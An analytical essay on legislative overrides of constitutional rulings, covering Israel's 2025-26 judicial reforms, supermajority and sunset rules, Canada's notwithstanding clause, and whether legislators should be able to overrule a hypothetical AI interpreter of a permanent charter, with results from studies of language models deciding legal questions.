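In March 2025 the coalition changed how Israel appoints judges, with only one vote against because the opposition again boycotted the final vote. The law kept three judges on the nine-member committee but replaced its two Israel Bar Association members with lawyers, one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition. Supreme Court appointments would need five votes instead of seven, including one from each political side, according to Globes' *החוק לשינוי הרכב הוועדה לבחירת שופטים בוטל בטרומית*. This took away the three judges' veto and gave one to each political camp.

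This was much milder than Levin's original plan because it didn't let the coalition fill the Court by itself. Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar calls the changes moderate, although he sponsored the seven-vote rule in 2008. Critics fear that the two camps will trade appointments of loyalists. According to the repeal bill's explanatory notes, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading*, the public may come to identify judges with a political camp.

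The Court heard challenges to this law in June 2026 with 11 judges, because four of its 15 seats were vacant, according to שפיר (2026), in *בג"ץ ידון בהרכב מלא בעתירות נגד שינוי הוועדה לבחירת שופטים*. JNS's *Israeli High Court hears petitions against law reshaping judicial selection committee* reports that the government defended the law partly on the ground that elected politicians should have more say in choosing judges who can overturn legislation. This is the argument for an override applied to appointments. Choosing judges changes rulings more slowly than overriding them does, but it also affects rulings that politicians would not bother to override.

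### The new Knesset votes to repeal

Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority in the election of 27 October 2026. Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, leads a bloc with 48 seats, and two mostly Arab parties with another 19 seats also oppose Netanyahu. Karmel reports in *Knesset advances bills to scrap Netanyahu's judicial and media overhauls* that this majority elected a speaker and began repealing the reforms while Netanyahu was still caretaker prime minister.

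The appointments repeal passed its first reading on the night of 30 November by 60 votes to 43. (The Jerusalem Post printed "60 to 4", apparently by mistake.) A second bill, which passed by 53 votes to 35, would repeal a July 2026 law that lets ministers ignore the attorney general's legal opinions. That law was due to take effect in January 2027. Both bills need two more readings.

In Israel, amending a Basic Law can take fewer votes than passing a law that overrides one. The appointments bill would amend the Basic Law on the judiciary, which sets no special majority, so 60 votes were enough. The same 60 members could not have passed a law like the meat ban, because overriding freedom of occupation takes 61.

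Roy Folkman, a lawmaker in Eisenkot's party, defended the repeal by saying that Basic Laws "cannot be amended by a simple majority", according to The Jewish Press' *Knesset begins reversing Netanyahu government's judicial and media reforms* (2026). This is mostly wrong as a statement of law, and his own side was amending a Basic Law by simple majority. It makes more sense as a view of what the law should be. Levin promised the Knesset that everything it repealed would return "with even greater force".

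Some opponents of the reform worry about this too. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel needs a 'Thin Constitution' to end the battle over judicial reform*, the legal scholar Yedidia Stern argues that the Knesset may fairly repeal laws that have not yet taken effect, but should wait before repealing the appointments law, which is already in force. The committee wasn't due to meet soon, so waiting would do little harm. He wants a short constitution about the structure of government, adopted by broad consensus. In ynet, the law professors Liav Orgad and Gideon Sapir propose suspending the reform laws for six months while the parties negotiate. They expect Eisenkot's bloc to lose interest in a compromise once it has repealed everything. That seems likely, and it is also the main reason his bloc would refuse their proposal.

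### Is an override still possible?

ערוץ 7's *רוטמן* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Rothman said an override clause would be the next Knesset's top priority. He added that a Supreme Court ruling that contradicts a statute has no force. This position is more radical than an override, which accepts that rulings have force until the legislature acts. His side then lost the election, and the two bills Likud advanced in November were about other matters.

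Demand for an override persists because the Court keeps ruling on questions that decide whether coalitions survive. In July 2026 the Knesset passed a law that stopped the police from arresting ultra-Orthodox men who evade the military draft. Nine judges later struck it down unanimously, according to ערוץ 7's *בג"ץ ביטל פה אחד את החוק שהקפיא את מעצרי העריקים החרדים*. Eight found that it seriously violated equality, which is the kind of ruling an override could reverse. But all nine also held that the text differed so much from the bill approved at first reading that it had never properly passed that stage. A majority with the power to override rights rulings might therefore still lose on procedure, unless it also changed the procedural rules.

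Eisenkot has until 20 December 2026 to form a government, assuming the customary extension. If he fails, President Isaac Herzog is expected to turn to Netanyahu, whose allies could regain control of the Knesset's agenda before the repeals become law.

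## What do supermajorities, time limits and delays do to an override?

Supermajorities, time limits and delays make an override harder, shorter-lived or slower without forbidding it. The override that set off Israel's protests needed 61 votes. One that needed 80, or that made legislators wait for an election, would probably have alarmed fewer people.

Legislators with an override power can err by setting aside a correct ruling or by leaving a mistaken one in place. Supermajorities, time limits and delays make the first error rarer and the second more common. Suppose a court strikes down 100 laws and misreads the charter in 20 of those cases. If nobody can overrule it, 20 mistakes stand. If a simple majority can override rulings, and sets aside 12 of the mistaken ones and 24 of the correct ones, 8 of the court's mistakes remain and the legislature adds 24, for a total of 32. A two-thirds rule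 that allowed 6 of the useful overrides and only 4 of the harmful ones would cut the total to 18. But if the rule merely halved both kinds, the total would be 26, still more than the 20 with no override.

These numbers are invented, and nobody could collect real ones without first agreeing on which rulings were correct. But the logic holds for any numbers. A high threshold improves on a low one if it stops more harmful overrides than useful ones. It improves on having no override only if it lets through more useful overrides than harmful ones.

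| Friction | Error it prevents | Error it creates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger majority | A governing party sets aside a correct ruling by itself | A minority keeps a mistaken ruling in place | Finland's five-sixths vote |
| Expiry | An override continues because nobody reconsiders it | A useful correction lapses | Canada's five years |
| Intervening election | A majority overrides against the voters' wishes | A mistaken ruling stands for years | Wheeler and Bone's plan of 1937 |
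| Waiting for the last appeal | Legislators override a ruling that a higher court would have reversed | A good law stays out of force during the appeals | Kahana's proposal for Canada |
| Ban on pre-emptive use | Legislators override a right before any court has said what it requires | An urgent law comes too late | Also part of Kahana's proposal |
| Duty to give reasons | Legislators hide which right they are overriding, and why | Formulaic reasons, or judges who decide whether the reasons are good enough | Queensland's statement of exceptional circumstances |
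| Referral to a court | Voters judge an override without an independent opinion | Politicians ignore the court and weaken its authority | Manitoba's act of 2026 |

### Larger majorities

A two-thirds or five-sixths rule works best when the parties disagree, because a government then needs votes from people who have reasons to refuse if it wants to override an awkward ruling. It does much less when the parties agree and the people who lose are unpopular. The 2011 motion in the British House of Commons to keep the ban on prisoner voting had 91 percent support, which would have met even Finland's five-sixths rule.

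The effect of a supermajority rule also depends on whether it counts votes cast or all members. Only 256 of the 650 British MPs voted on the motion about prisoners' voting rights, so a rule requiring two-thirds of all members would have blocked it.

A high threshold also protects mistaken rulings. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the US Supreme Court struck down the first federal child labor law by five votes to four. In 1924 more than two-thirds of each house of Congress voted for an amendment that would have allowed such laws, but by 1937 only 28 of the necessary 36 states had ratified it. Congress had reached the two-thirds majorities that Wheeler and Bone would have required for an override, but the extra requirement of ratification by the states kept the ruling in place until the Court overruled it in 1941.

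### Poland and Romania

Poland and Romania both used to let parliament overrule a constitutional court by a special majority. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal began hearing cases in 1986, under communist rule. If the Tribunal found a statute unconstitutional, the Sejm, the lower house, could reject the ruling by two-thirds of the votes cast, with at least half of the deputies present. The Sejm kept this power after communism fell, though it seems to have used it only occasionally. The 1997 constitution made the Tribunal's judgments final, but for two years the Sejm could still reject most rulings on statutes older than the constitution.

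Poland's two-thirds requirement for an override was a formality while the Communist Party controlled parliament. After the free elections of 1991, when many parties won seats, it became a serious obstacle.

Romania's rule covered only laws that the Constitutional Court had reviewed before the president signed them. If the court objected, parliament could override the objection by passing the law again in the same words with the votes of two-thirds of the members of each chamber. It is unclear whether parliament ever did so. A constitutional revision removed this power. Voters approved the revision in a referendum on 18 and 19 October 2003, according to the Constitutional Court of Romania's *Constitution of Romania* (2003).

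Romania's parliament needed a two-thirds majority either to override a ruling or to propose a constitutional amendment, but an amendment also needed voters' approval in a referendum. The override therefore let a parliament with that majority avoid asking the voters, but each override saved only one law and left the constitution's text unchanged.

### Supermajorities among judges

Lawmakers can also require more than a simple majority of judges to strike down a law. Levin's plan, for example, called for 12 of Israel's 15 judges. The best argument for such a rule is that a closely divided court may well be wrong. In *Dagenhart*, a six-vote rule would have saved the child labor law without any override.

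Supporters also argue that a supermajority rule forces judges to find consensus and makes their rulings more legitimate. Erez (2026), in *Supermajority in Supreme Courts*, disagrees. The US Supreme Court has no such rule, but its six conservative justices often vote together, so many of its major rulings already have six votes, yet public trust has not improved. If judges vote in fixed blocs, a larger majority shows only that one bloc is larger. This is a good reply to the claim about legitimacy, but it doesn't answer the argument from error.

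A supermajority rule also gives a minority of judges a veto. Erez warns that a high enough threshold can end judicial review in practice while leaving it in the constitution. Peru came close to this in the 1990s, when six of the Constitutional Tribunal's seven judges had to agree to strike down a law. In 1997 the tribunal considered a law that would let President Alberto Fujimori run for a third term. Only three judges voted against it, so they declared it inapplicable to him instead of striking it down. Congress then dismissed all three, which left too few judges to strike down any law until 2000.

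Vacancies can have the same effect without any dismissals. South Korea's Constitutional Court needs six of its nine judges to strike down a law. In October 2024 three judges retired and politicians did not replace them for months, so all six remaining judges would have had to agree to strike down a law. Israel had 11 Supreme Court judges in June 2026. If Levin's rule had required 12 votes regardless of vacancies, the Court could not have struck down any law.

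Erez finds a growing correlation between these reforms and democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks by an elected government. In Poland, for example, a new government passed a law in December 2015 requiring two-thirds of the judges to agree in the Constitutional Tribunal's most important cases, with at least 13 of the 15 present. Less than twenty years earlier, the Sejm had lost its power to overrule the Tribunal by a two-thirds vote. The Tribunal struck the law down in March 2016, and the government refused to publish the judgment.

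The correlation doesn't show that a supermajority rule for judges causes backsliding, because governments that want to weaken a court have a reason to adopt such a rule. The Czech Republic requires nine of 15 judges to strike down a law, and its court has struck down many. Erez puts more weight on how the rule combines with other features of a system, above all who appoints the judges. That seems right, because a court that politicians don't control can work under a moderate supermajority rule, but a government that also chooses the judges needs only a few loyal ones to protect all its laws.

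### Waiting for voters or judges

An election can come before an override takes effect or before its renewal. Under Wheeler and Bone's plan, the law would have stayed out of force until voters had chosen a new Congress. In Canada, the law operates immediately, and voters usually elect a new legislature before the override expires after five years. Delaying the law harms the people it was meant to help if the court was wrong, while letting it operate before an election harms the people whose rights the court was right to protect.

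Leckey notes that most scholars link the length of the Canadian term to the maximum life of a legislature, but that St-Hilaire and his co-authors find the link unconvincing. Elections are in any case an imprecise way to judge an override, since a voter who likes a government's tax policy but dislikes its override has only one vote.

Requiring legislators to wait for a court ruling can delay an override for years. Canada's Supreme Court ruled on Bill 21 more than seven years after Quebec enacted it, which is longer than an override lasts. A ban on pre-emptive use would have stopped half of the better-known Canadian overrides, including those aimed at strikes, which are of little use if the government has to wait for a court. But it would also have given courts time to consider the rights of the workers ordered back to their jobs.

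### Reasons and referrals

A legislature can meet a duty to give reasons with almost no effort, and the duty's effect depends on who enforces it. In 1990, the constitutional scholar Lorraine Weinrib criticized the *Ford* ruling for not requiring legislatures to specify how a law affects rights. If courts could invalidate an override because its reasons were poor, judges would regain much of the control they lose through the override, but if nobody can, a government may reuse the same paragraph every time. Even when a government gives its reasons frankly, the law may still pass, as happened in Queensland.

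Manitoba has tried to make up for the lack of an earlier ruling by requiring a court's opinion after an override. Premier Wab Kinew's government introduced this requirement in 2025 as Bill 50, *The Constitutional Questions Amendment Act* (Legislative Assembly of Manitoba). The bill did not pass that session, and the government brought it back in March 2026 as Bill 4, with the same title and rules but a new preamble. Members passed it "on division", meaning over some opposition but without a counted vote (Legislative Assembly, *Votes and Proceedings No. 64*, 2026). It received royal assent and took effect on 1 June 2026 (Legislative Assembly, *Status of Bills*, 2026).

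Under the new law, if a Manitoba act uses the notwithstanding clause, the cabinet must refer it to the province's Court of Appeal within 90 days of enactment. The court must say whether the act violates any right the clause can override and, if so, whether the violation is justified under section 1. *The Constitutional Questions Act* (1986), which the new law amends, requires the judges to give reasons and lets dissenters give theirs. The opinion does not affect the act's operation. According to the Government of Manitoba, Kinew said that voters need the information before an election and that no Manitoba government has ever used the clause.

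Under this design, nobody has to find a claimant or pay for years of litigation. The duty seems to apply to renewals, since a renewal is also an act containing a declaration. The design might remain workable even if the court in the Saskatchewan appeal rejects judicial declarations. Wagner objected that such declarations draw courts into advisory questions, but Canadian governments have long asked courts for advisory opinions through references of this kind.

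Its main weakness is that it is an ordinary statute, so a government could avoid the court by exempting its law in the same act that overrode the Charter. The statute also sets no deadline for the court's answer, and it can't make a government argue that a breach is justified. If judges hear only the other side, they will probably find that the breach isn't justified. Quebec's attorney general chose not to argue that any breaches in Bill 21 were justified, according to CityNews' *Quebec premier criticizes Wab Kinew for describing Bill 21 as 'legislated racism'* (2026).

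The provinces most likely to use the clause are also the least likely to copy Manitoba. GX94 reports that Saskatchewan's opposition New Democrats introduced a similar bill, but the province's government is now defending an override in the Supreme Court.

The reaction to the Bill 21 ruling suggests how politicians might treat an advisory opinion. Kinew welcomed the judges' finding that the law violated rights and called the law "legislative racism". Quebec's premier demanded a retraction and said the ruling had confirmed that the province's secularism was valid. Each relied on the part of the judgment that suited him, so an opinion may give voters better arguments without changing many minds.

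### How long does a temporary override last?

Under a five-year limit, the people who want to keep an override must act to renew it. Suppose each renewal passes with probability *r*, whatever happened before. The first term is certain, the second happens with probability *r*, the third with probability *r*², and so on. The expected number of terms is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*), so an override lasts 5/(1 − *r*) years on average.

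| Chance that each renewal passes | Average life | Chance of lasting at least 25 years | Chance of lasting at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 years | 6 percent | Almost none |
| 0.8 | 25 years | 41 percent | 1 percent |
| 0.95 | 100 years | 81 percent | 38 percent |

Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 15 years to the average, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 75. A sunset therefore works well against controversial overrides but does little against those that a stable majority supports.

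Real renewals aren't independent, and this makes long overrides more common than the formula suggests. If half of all overrides have a renewal chance of 0.5 and the other half 0.95, the average chance is 0.725, for which the formula gives a life of about 18 years. The true average is 55 years, because the first half last 10 years on average and the second half 100. Most overrides with the lower chance lapse early, so about 93 percent of those that reach 25 years have the higher chance. An old override is therefore much more likely to pass its next renewal than a new one.

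Quebec's renewal of Bill 21 in 2024 was far from a fresh decision. The Coalition Avenir Québec, which sought the renewal, had passed the law itself in 2019 and won 90 of the Assembly's 125 seats in 2022. No court had formally declared that the law breached the overridden rights, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had decided that it had no jurisdiction to rule on the question, as Mondaq's *UR Pride Case* recounts. The legislators therefore had little more official guidance than in 2019.

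The next vote, in 2029, will not be independent either, because St-Pierre Plamondon's party also supported the law in 2019. He leads a minority government, which gives opponents some hope, but it would be hard to find a party that made ending the law a condition of its support.

A law can also make its own renewal easier. Justices Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin wrote that Bill 21 influences the life choices and mobility of religious minorities. A woman who wears a headscarf may train for another job or move to Ontario, and after ten years fewer of those affected will work in Quebec's schools or plan to. Legislators will then hear fewer complaints, and some may conclude that the law does little harm.

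Renewal can become routine in other ways. Quebec kept renewing the declarations that protected religious instruction in its public schools until 2008, more than twenty years after it first made them. Under *Ford*, a single act can insert declarations into many statutes, so a government could renew all its overrides in one vote. Israel removed the time limit on its meat law.

In the Bill 21 case, Ottawa argued that legislatures may not use the notwithstanding clause "to distort or annihilate" Charter rights, as Castanet's *Ford denounces federal position on notwithstanding clause in swipe at Carney, Fraser* reports. Ontario answered that the clause is not a defect for judges to correct. Three judges accepted that an override cannot permanently impair a right, but this limit is hard to apply because each renewal lasts only five years. A judge would have to explain why, for example, the fourth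 renewal was unlawful when the third was not.

A charter could avoid this problem by capping the number of renewals or requiring a larger majority each time, such as half the members, then 60 percent, then two-thirds. Either rule would make permanent overrides rare, but both rest on the assumption that the court was right. If it was wrong, legislators would have to win a harder vote every five years to preserve the correct reading, and would eventually lose, while the court's mistake would need no vote to stand.

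## Can a charter stay fixed if politicians may overrule its AI interpreter?

Because judges retire and their successors can overrule them, a court's mistakes seldom last forever, but its correct rulings can be overturned too. Founders who want a charter to mean the same thing in two hundred years therefore have a reason to want an interpreter that never retires, and several writers think advanced AI could be one.

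### Why bind an AI to a founding text?

Copying a charter preserves its words but doesn't show how its founders would have answered questions they never considered. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) illustrates this with the Bible, whose writers didn't record enough of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies raise. An AI could question a charter's founders at length about how each clause should apply in awkward cases, and keep their answers.

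Founders also worry about loyalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a regime can never be sure of its human supporters, but could much more easily ensure that AI supporters stay loyal. Rivals who don't trust each other might want an AI interpreter too. According to Finnveden and his co-authors, they could jointly design an AI that embodies their compromise and give it the power to enforce the terms. Others might want one to protect basic rights or enforce a ban on weapons that could destroy civilization.

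AI companies already train models to apply written principles, which they call constitutions, to the models' own outputs, a method described in *Living constitutions* (2026). An AI interpreter would instead apply a charter to people. An article in Lawfare points out that AI constitutions do not come from a democratic process that signals the consent of the governed. A state's charter could have that consent, at least from the people alive when it was adopted.

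### How a reading could stay the same

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It mainly argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Storing the values is the easy part. Suppose accidents corrupt 1 percent of the digits in each stored copy. If the institution takes the majority reading of three copies, a digit comes out wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and with five copies about 0.001 percent. These rates hold only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep the copies far enough apart that no single earthquake could damage them all.

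An AI interpreter can drift even if its original version is stored perfectly, because it has to learn new facts to apply an old charter to a changed world, and learning may alter its values. For hard or important cases, Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting a fresh copy of the original version and telling it only what it needs to know to judge the dispute. The institution could start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and have them discuss the answer. Less-informed copies could also question more experienced ones.

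In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares consulting an AI interpreter to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means. He adds in a shorter summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, that their views would be decisive. But Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution let Congress create a national bank. A charter with more than one founder needs a way to settle such disagreements. Finnveden and his co-authors favor a central interpreter whose judgment everyone follows. They recognize that this creates a single point of failure, and suggest having several interpreters settle their differences before anyone applies the ruling.

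It is harder to tell drift from a sensible response to new facts. On this account, an interpreter has probably drifted if its view plainly contradicts the founders' stated values, if an original copy rejects a fair summary of that view, or if its answer depends on the order in which it heard the arguments. If the copies still can't agree, a cautious institution could choose a safe compromise and avoid the question in future. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy or technology to prevent awkward questions, and an incoherent charter could then survive because nobody was allowed to think it through.

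### What the argument leaves open

The report assesses what is feasible and says little about how likely anyone is to do it. It expresses fair confidence about storage and about a dominant institution's ability to defend itself. It expresses less confidence that designers can align an AI (make it reliably pursue the intended goals) or rule out every source of drift. An institution of this kind would also need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power.

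More recent work supports their caution about alignment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems won't help it violate other countries' sovereignty. According to the paper, AI behavior is difficult to steer reliably, and steering that lasts through many generations of AI systems is likely to be even harder.

None of the proposed checks deals well with a misunderstanding that was there from the start. Restarting the original removes whatever the interpreter picked up later, but if the original misread a clause, every fresh copy will misread it too. Errors like this aren't independent, so five copies would vote unanimously for the same mistake.

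An override could correct such a mistake, and Finnveden and his co-authors leave room for one. They note that an institution could be stable against everything except certain people's decisions, and think it might be good to keep a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill discusses who would have the final say over a superintelligent AI. He thinks the obvious arrangement is for the governing board of the project that builds the AI to decide when its constitution is unclear or needs changing. Neither he nor Finnveden's group compares ways for a legislature to overrule the interpreter, so what politicians would do with an override has to be inferred from how they have treated human courts.

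### Four designs over forty years

Suppose a charter that nobody may amend contains the clause from the hospital example, "No one shall be punished for peaceful speech". An AI interprets it, and voters elect a legislature every four years for ten terms.

In one scenario, the AI correctly rules that fining people for standing quietly outside a hospital with a placard breaches the clause. The party that wants the fine governs in terms 1 to 3 and 6 to 8. Its rivals, who agree with the ruling, govern in the other four.

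In the other story, the AI's reading of the charter drifts. It first accepts a law that fines protesters for blocking ambulances, but from term 3 it treats any fine arising from a protest as a punishment for speech. Both parties want to keep the ambulance law.

| Design | The AI is right | The AI has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| No override | Nobody pays the hospital fine in any term | The ambulance law is void for eight terms |
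| Declaration only | The fine applies for six terms if the rivals repeal it whenever they govern, and for ten if they never do | The ambulance law always applies, but under a mistaken declaration for eight terms |
| Override of one ruling, which lapses each term | The fine applies for six terms | The ambulance law survives if legislators vote to save it in each of eight terms |
| Power to replace the reading for good | The clause allows the fine, and similar ones elsewhere, for six to ten terms | One vote restores the correct reading in every case |

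A charter can lose its practical effect even if its wording stays the same, and a mistaken interpretation of it can become permanent. The four designs trade off these two risks.

Without an override, the clause keeps its full effect as long as the AI interprets it correctly, but an error may never be corrected. The US Supreme Court's mistaken ruling on child labor lasted 23 years, until a Court with different members overruled it. An AI that the institution keeps restoring to its original state would not change as the Court did. A restart might fix drift that came from learning, but an error in the original would survive every restart and continue past forty years. Politicians who cannot overrule an interpreter may also attack it, as Peru's Congress did when it dismissed three judges. MacAskill's plan would prevent this by having military and police robots obey the charter, but that would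 give an interpreter that may be wrong control of the army.

An AI that can only issue declarations can do little damage through its mistakes, but its correct declarations also offer little protection. The rivals must find time for a repeal each time they return to power, and New Zealand's record suggests that they may not do so. Repeated mistakes would also make it easier for ministers to dismiss correct declarations.

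An override that expires limits the damage from a hostile majority, because the correct reading stays in force elsewhere and the majority's rivals can later end a fine by letting the override lapse. But an override that every new majority is very likely to renew can last for generations. Expiring overrides are also an unreliable remedy if the AI has drifted. If it now reads the charter as protecting protesters who block ambulances, for example, one forgotten renewal would let them do so without penalty.

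The power to replace the AI's reading is the best of the four for correcting drift, if legislators can recognize the drift, but the worst for protecting a correct ruling. If the two parties kept reversing each other on the hospital fine, the clause's meaning would change in terms 1, 4, 6 and 9 while its text stayed the same. If the second party left the first party's reading in place, the AI would apply it as consistently as it had applied the correct one, and the legislature's error could become permanent.

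Replacement would also interfere with MacAskill's safeguard against drift, which is to reload the original AI periodically and check that the others still follow the charter. Without the legislature's new reading, the original would report every AI that followed that reading as disloyal. The institution would have to write the new reading into the original or tell the original to accept it, and after enough changes there would be no independent record of what the founders meant. An override that expires avoids this, because the institution can keep a separate list of exceptions with end dates and leave the original unchanged.

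### Does an override keep a charter faithful?

The case for an override starts with the fact that the interpreter can be wrong. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes constitutions for the AI agents that will manage things like buildings and energy. A digital twin, a computer model of the physical system, would check whether the agents follow the rules. The paper concedes that a constitution enforced by a fallible verifier "inherits that fallibility". This problem is likely to be worse for rules about speech than for rules about heating, because no measurement can show that the verifier is wrong about speech.

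Using more AI to check the AI has a drawback too. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the more one AI oversees another, the less transparent the system becomes to people. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says that AI agents might reason about law in ways others cannot follow, but might also produce more consistent laws. A legislature outside the system would at least meet Fallon's condition for a useful second veto, since its errors would have different causes from the AI's.

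*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people subject to AI-backed decisions need a "credible second look", meaning prompt, impartial reconsideration and an explanation they can understand. This supports some kind of review, but an appeal fits better than a legislative override because a legislature is hardly impartial about its own law. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes something closer to an appeal court. Its "AI Court" would keep a public collection of cases showing what an AI constitution means, which developers could use to train later models. Such a body could correct drift without giving the decision to the politicians who lost the case.

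Another argument for giving elected politicians the last word is that some questions are theirs to decide by right. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which is about American government agencies, argues that choices between competing values need a democratic legitimacy that no technical system can supply, however capable. It warns of "values laundering", in which an algorithm makes a moral choice look neutral. For the largest questions, it proposes that AI set out the choice and identify who would win and lose, and that democratic institutions decide. Applied to a charter, this points to the declaration-only design. But the argument gives no reason to think that politicians would follow the charter more faithfully than the AI would.

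### Does an override end its permanence?

A charter whose meaning only a legislature can change is no more stable than that legislature. Founders therefore gain little from building an AI interpreter that never changes its readings if a simple majority can replace them. *Living constitutions* supports AI constitutions that develop over time, but accepts that they lose their function if they are too fluid.

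An override could also entrench the government instead of the charter. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to become secure for the next twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. His example is a world government, but a majority that can replace the AI's reading of any clause could do the same, starting with the clauses on elections. The AI would then enforce the government's version of the charter, which would no longer restrain the government.

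Canada's notwithstanding clause cannot be used to override voting rights, which suggests the partial remedy of barring legislatures from overriding the AI on elections or on the rules of the override itself. Israel's meat law, which outlived its time limit, shows why the override's own rules need this protection. But nobody could correct the AI's interpretation of the protected clauses, where an error would do the most to entrench whoever benefited from it.

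### Should later generations be bound at all?

Some writers would object to a permanent charter even if its interpreter never made a mistake. *How to Make the Future Better* quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. Building on this, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions end after a period such as 20 years unless people reauthorize them, because AGI could make commitments indefinite. If AI made history move much faster, the limit could be an amount of computation instead of a number of years.

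His example of a successful temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and these took effect four years later. This is good evidence that temporary agreements are easier to make, though we can learn little from it about whether people would treat a bill of rights the same way.

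Jefferson's objection applies to human constitutions too, but an AI interpreter makes it stronger. Under a human court, each generation gets some say in an old text because it supplies the judges. MacAskill thinks moral progress may depend on this kind of turnover, with new people growing up free to form different views. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that we are very far from the moral truth and shouldn't lock in present Western values. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) likewise warns that the values in today's systems could become "petrified" while people's moral understanding moves on.

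On Jefferson's principle, an override is welcome because it makes the charter less permanent. But a legislature that permanently replaces a reading also binds later generations, who consented to neither the new reading nor the charter. An override that expires, or a charter that needs reauthorizing, fits the principle much better. Consent may also mean less in future. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose designers choose their preferences, so a later generation might approve the charter because an earlier one designed it to.

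The best reply to Jefferson is that some protections are worth keeping even if a later majority wants to drop them. If a ban on slavery had to be reauthorized every 20 years, a deadlocked legislature could end it by accident. MacAskill acknowledges that failing to lock in one's values might seem morally reckless if doing so risks a fascist takeover. Finnveden and his co-authors think some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from becoming permanent later.

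A charter could make fewer things permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* describes people who are unsure what they want for the distant future and might make only the conditions for deliberation permanent. MacAskill says in his 2022 book, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), that if lock-in will happen anyway, we should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". The post criticizes him for giving too little weight to individual conscience, which a charter of this kind would have to protect. A shorter charter would leave more for later generations to decide and give politicians fewer rulings to resent. But people would still disagree about what counts as free deliberation, and the founders would have to choose who could overrule the AI on that.

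## Should legislators overrule an interpreter more capable than they are?

An override can correct an AI interpreter only if legislators can tell when the AI is wrong. If the AI interprets the charter better than they do, many of their corrections will be mistakes. Nobody has built such an interpreter, but researchers have given legal questions to language models.

### How well do language models interpret law?

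In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions with numerical answers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, or how many weeks police may track a suspect's car without a warrant. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied less, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also favored the government and companies more than people did, and their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The researchers want more work to confirm these patterns. Their test was also narrow, since they told the models to give a number without reasoning, and about half the people answered a different question, about the ideal amount.

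Models do better when the law has a definite answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 61 US federal judges. According to the French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the judges had to decide which state's law governed a car accident. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, which party seemed more sympathetic, and whether the court had to apply a firm rule (the law of the place of the accident) or a looser standard (the law of the state most closely connected to the parties).

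According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 percent, o4-mini 79 percent and GPT-4.1 50 percent. Newer models have since replaced all of these. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 within four months of each other, so a poor result from an old model is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

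Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI* (2025), tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has also replaced, on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had once decided. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to behave more like a judge.

An AI model is not necessarily the better judge, because a human judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Founders who want their charter to mean the same thing for centuries might still prefer the model, but they would have to be confident that none of their rules needed an exception.

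Other favorable results are harder to interpret. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model tested chose criminal sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges did. This is partly because of the benchmark, since a machine that always gave the average sentence would score perfectly even if that average was unjust. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, reports that sixteen professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who wrote them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. That is impressive, but it measures how good an answer looks to an expert, and a wrong answer can still look good.

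### Changing the question, or the model

Small changes in wording can change a model's answer. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models on grading other models' text, a task unrelated to law, using pairs of instructions that differed only in phrasing. On all four tasks, a model's answers to the same item matched less often across the two phrasings than when the identical instruction was repeated. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found the same inconsistency in models' answers about the ordinary meaning of legal language, and at best a moderate correlation with human answers. It is weaker evidence about today's systems because most of its models had received little training after the initial stage of learning from text.

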